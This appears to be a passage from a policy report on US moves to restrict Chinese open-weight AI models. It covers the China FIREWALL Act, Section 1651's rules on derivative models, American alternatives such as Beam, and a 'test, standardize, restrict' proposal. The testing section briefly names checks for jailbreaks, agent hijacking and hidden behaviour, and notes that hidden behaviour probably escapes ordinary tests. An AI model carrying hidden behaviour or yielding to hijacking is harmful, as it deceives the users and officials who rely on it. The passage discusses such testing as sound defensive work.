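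Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced a newer bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), on October 1. According to Zhou's summary, it would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The exception for security research is sensible, since the government could hardly test Chinese models without it.

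Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill applies only to the Defense Department but defines its target more broadly. It names ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
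|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's list of military companies | Defense Department | Direct contracts with 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu | In force for contracts since June 30 |
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek and products built with it | In force since July 24 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal government, with exceptions | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them | Introduced in the House on October 1 |
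| Section 1651 | Defense Department | Models from ten named Chinese developers and others, and their derivatives | In the Senate committee's bill in mid-October |

The definition of a derivative clearly covers a compressed, renamed copy of Qwen and Cursor's Composer 2, which Cursor fine-tuned from a Kimi model. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is a harder case because it has its own weights, but some of its early training data came from Kimi K2.5. If a lawyer decided that Inkling came "substantially" from Kimi, the Pentagon would have to reject one of the American alternatives to Chinese models.

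Even a clear definition is hard to enforce when a model's origins can't be seen. A company that builds one of Qwen's many derivatives into its own product need not tell customers. Without some form of disclosure, officials would have to rely on suppliers to state which models they used, and some suppliers may not know. The House Homeland Security Committee's report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running."

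These rules are the only American measures that can remove downloaded weights, because an agency can delete a model from its own machines. They could also affect private companies. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and hotels might drop the Chinese model for all its customers rather than maintain two versions of its product. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect among contractors and regulated companies.

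The defence bill is more likely to become law than the FIREWALL Act, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and negotiators could drop or narrow section 1651. The FIREWALL Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3.

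### American open models

Moolenaar and Garbarino also want the United States to make better open models. A committee aide quoted on Slashdot said the investigation was partly about whether companies had any choice besides costly or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees concluded that American developers did not yet offer an open model that competed on both price and performance.

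That is fair at the top of the market, where K3.1 Pro leads the open models on the Artificial Analysis index. It is less true of models that fit on one or two chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is far more popular than any Qwen of similar size. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 60 gigabytes, so it fits on a single Nvidia H100. A company that wants to summarise support calls may not need a larger model.

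Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open model, Beam, in early October. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model for programming and agents. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. K3 has more than five times as many parameters and uses more than four times as many for each token. At 4 bits per weight, Beam would fit on four H100s, while K3 would need twenty. Beam should therefore be much cheaper to run, but smaller models usually contain less knowledge, and it is not yet clear whether Beam can compete with K3 on difficult work.

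American open models also need funding. OpenAI can cover the cost from sales of its closed models, but it has a commercial reason not to let the open ones get too good. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection depend on investors. Nvidia has put about $800 million into Reflection, and by October it was discussing either a larger investment or hiring Reflection's core team, according to Zhou.

Nvidia is in some ways an ideal sponsor for American open models, since it sells more chips when more companies run their own models. But it also sells chips to companies that run Qwen or K3, so it has no strong reason to make sure the American models win. If it hired Reflection's core team, there might also be one fewer independent American developer.

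In November, the two chairmen urged Trump to support cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Government money could pay for models that no company has a reason to give away. Officials would have to choose which developers to fund, and a model that was competitive when they approved the money could be out of date by the time the money arrived.

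A good American model would give companies a reason to use something other than Qwen for their next project, though they could keep the copies they already have. Developers can switch models quickly, as the collapse in use of Meta's models on OpenRouter in 2025 showed. Chinese models could lose their lead in the same way, though embedded systems like DoorDash's would take longer to change.

### Testing before restricting

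The author of Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wants the government to collect evidence before it bans anything. The proposal has three steps:

1. CAISI tests Chinese models and publishes the results within days, preferably together with allied governments.
2. The government and American developers agree on standards for a trustworthy model, covering jailbreaks, agent hijacking, hidden behaviour and political bias.
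3. The Commerce Department uses the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

The standards would be voluntary at first. Large customers would ask cloud companies to meet them, and government contracts would eventually require them. A security guideline for defence contractors became binding in this way. The author estimates that a solid testing programme would cost $60 million a year. An earlier report by the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the government complete its risk assessments within 72 hours of release, and called for testing guidelines for cloud companies.

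Cloud companies leave much of this work to their customers. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The government has also been slow. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

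Testing suits downloaded weights better than a ban does. Every unaltered copy of K3 is identical, so a flaw that CAISI finds in one copy is in all of them, and the result stays valid as long as anyone uses that version. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can change it the day after the test. Derivatives also complicate testing, however, because fine-tuning can remove or introduce flaws.

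The proposal is too confident about its results. It treats hidden behaviour as measurable, although ordinary tests would probably miss it. It also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards, but GLM-5.2 did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests. If officials want the standards to persuade other governments, they will have to accept that a Chinese model might pass some of the tests. A standard for political bias would persuade more people if it also applied to American models.

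### The debate in Washington and Silicon Valley

Kratsios does not object to open weights themselves. In July, he wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but called covert copying on an industrial scale unacceptable. This distinction allows the administration to punish Moonshot while supporting Reflection, but it leaves open whether American companies should use a model that Kratsios believes Moonshot built with stolen technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Axios that distillation is "definitely a technical issue" rather than a matter for policy.

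David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, responded to K3 by complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for government approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

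Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants Americans to use Chinese open models, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". He also argues that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own chips and software, The Next Web reported. These arguments are separate, because Nvidia profits when an American company runs K3 on its chips, but this does nothing to stop Chinese companies from moving to Huawei. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that by the day after the weights came out, Alibaba's cloud business said its own chips could run K3, and a platform with Huawei chips could run it too.

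Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, fears a world dominated by open weights, while Kyle Chan of Brookings warns the United States against giving up on them. These concerns are compatible, since someone can worry that nobody can withdraw the most capable models after release and still not want all the popular open models to come from China.

Other critics of a ban think it would handicap only Americans. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models while American researchers could not. Attackers abroad would keep their copies too, so a ban would do little to improve cybersecurity. The commentary also warns that a crackdown could damage the safety talks between Washington and Beijing.

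Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of open technology. Others depend on facts:

- **The size of the American lead.** In July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put it at "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. K3's results allowed for a gap of several months, and American models have since pulled further ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. This weakens the case for emergency measures, though it matters less to a company that only needs a cheap model that works.
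- **Whether regulation is holding American developers back.** Sacks's argument depends on this, but K3 does not show it. American companies still had the two best public models when K3 came out, and they have released several stronger ones since. A compulsory approval process might slow them down more than the present rules do.
- **How much Chinese developers depend on American technology.** If Kratsios and the House committees are right that it is a great deal, better defences against distillation and tighter chip controls should slow the next Chinese models without any ban on using the current ones. If Ball is right that distillation plays only a supporting role, stopping it will have less effect.
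- **Whether other countries would join a ban.** European companies such as Siemens and Renault already use Chinese models, and their governments have shown little interest in stopping them. The committees recommend working with allies, which would answer part of the critics' objection if the allies agreed.
- **Whether Chinese models are crowding out American open ones.** The Just Security author thinks they are. If so, a ban might help companies like Reflection at home, but they would still face the same Chinese competition everywhere else.

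A ban would also hurt companies like DoorDash less if American models such as Beam or its successors matched Qwen and Kimi at a similar price. But fewer of these companies would then be starting new projects with Chinese models anyway.
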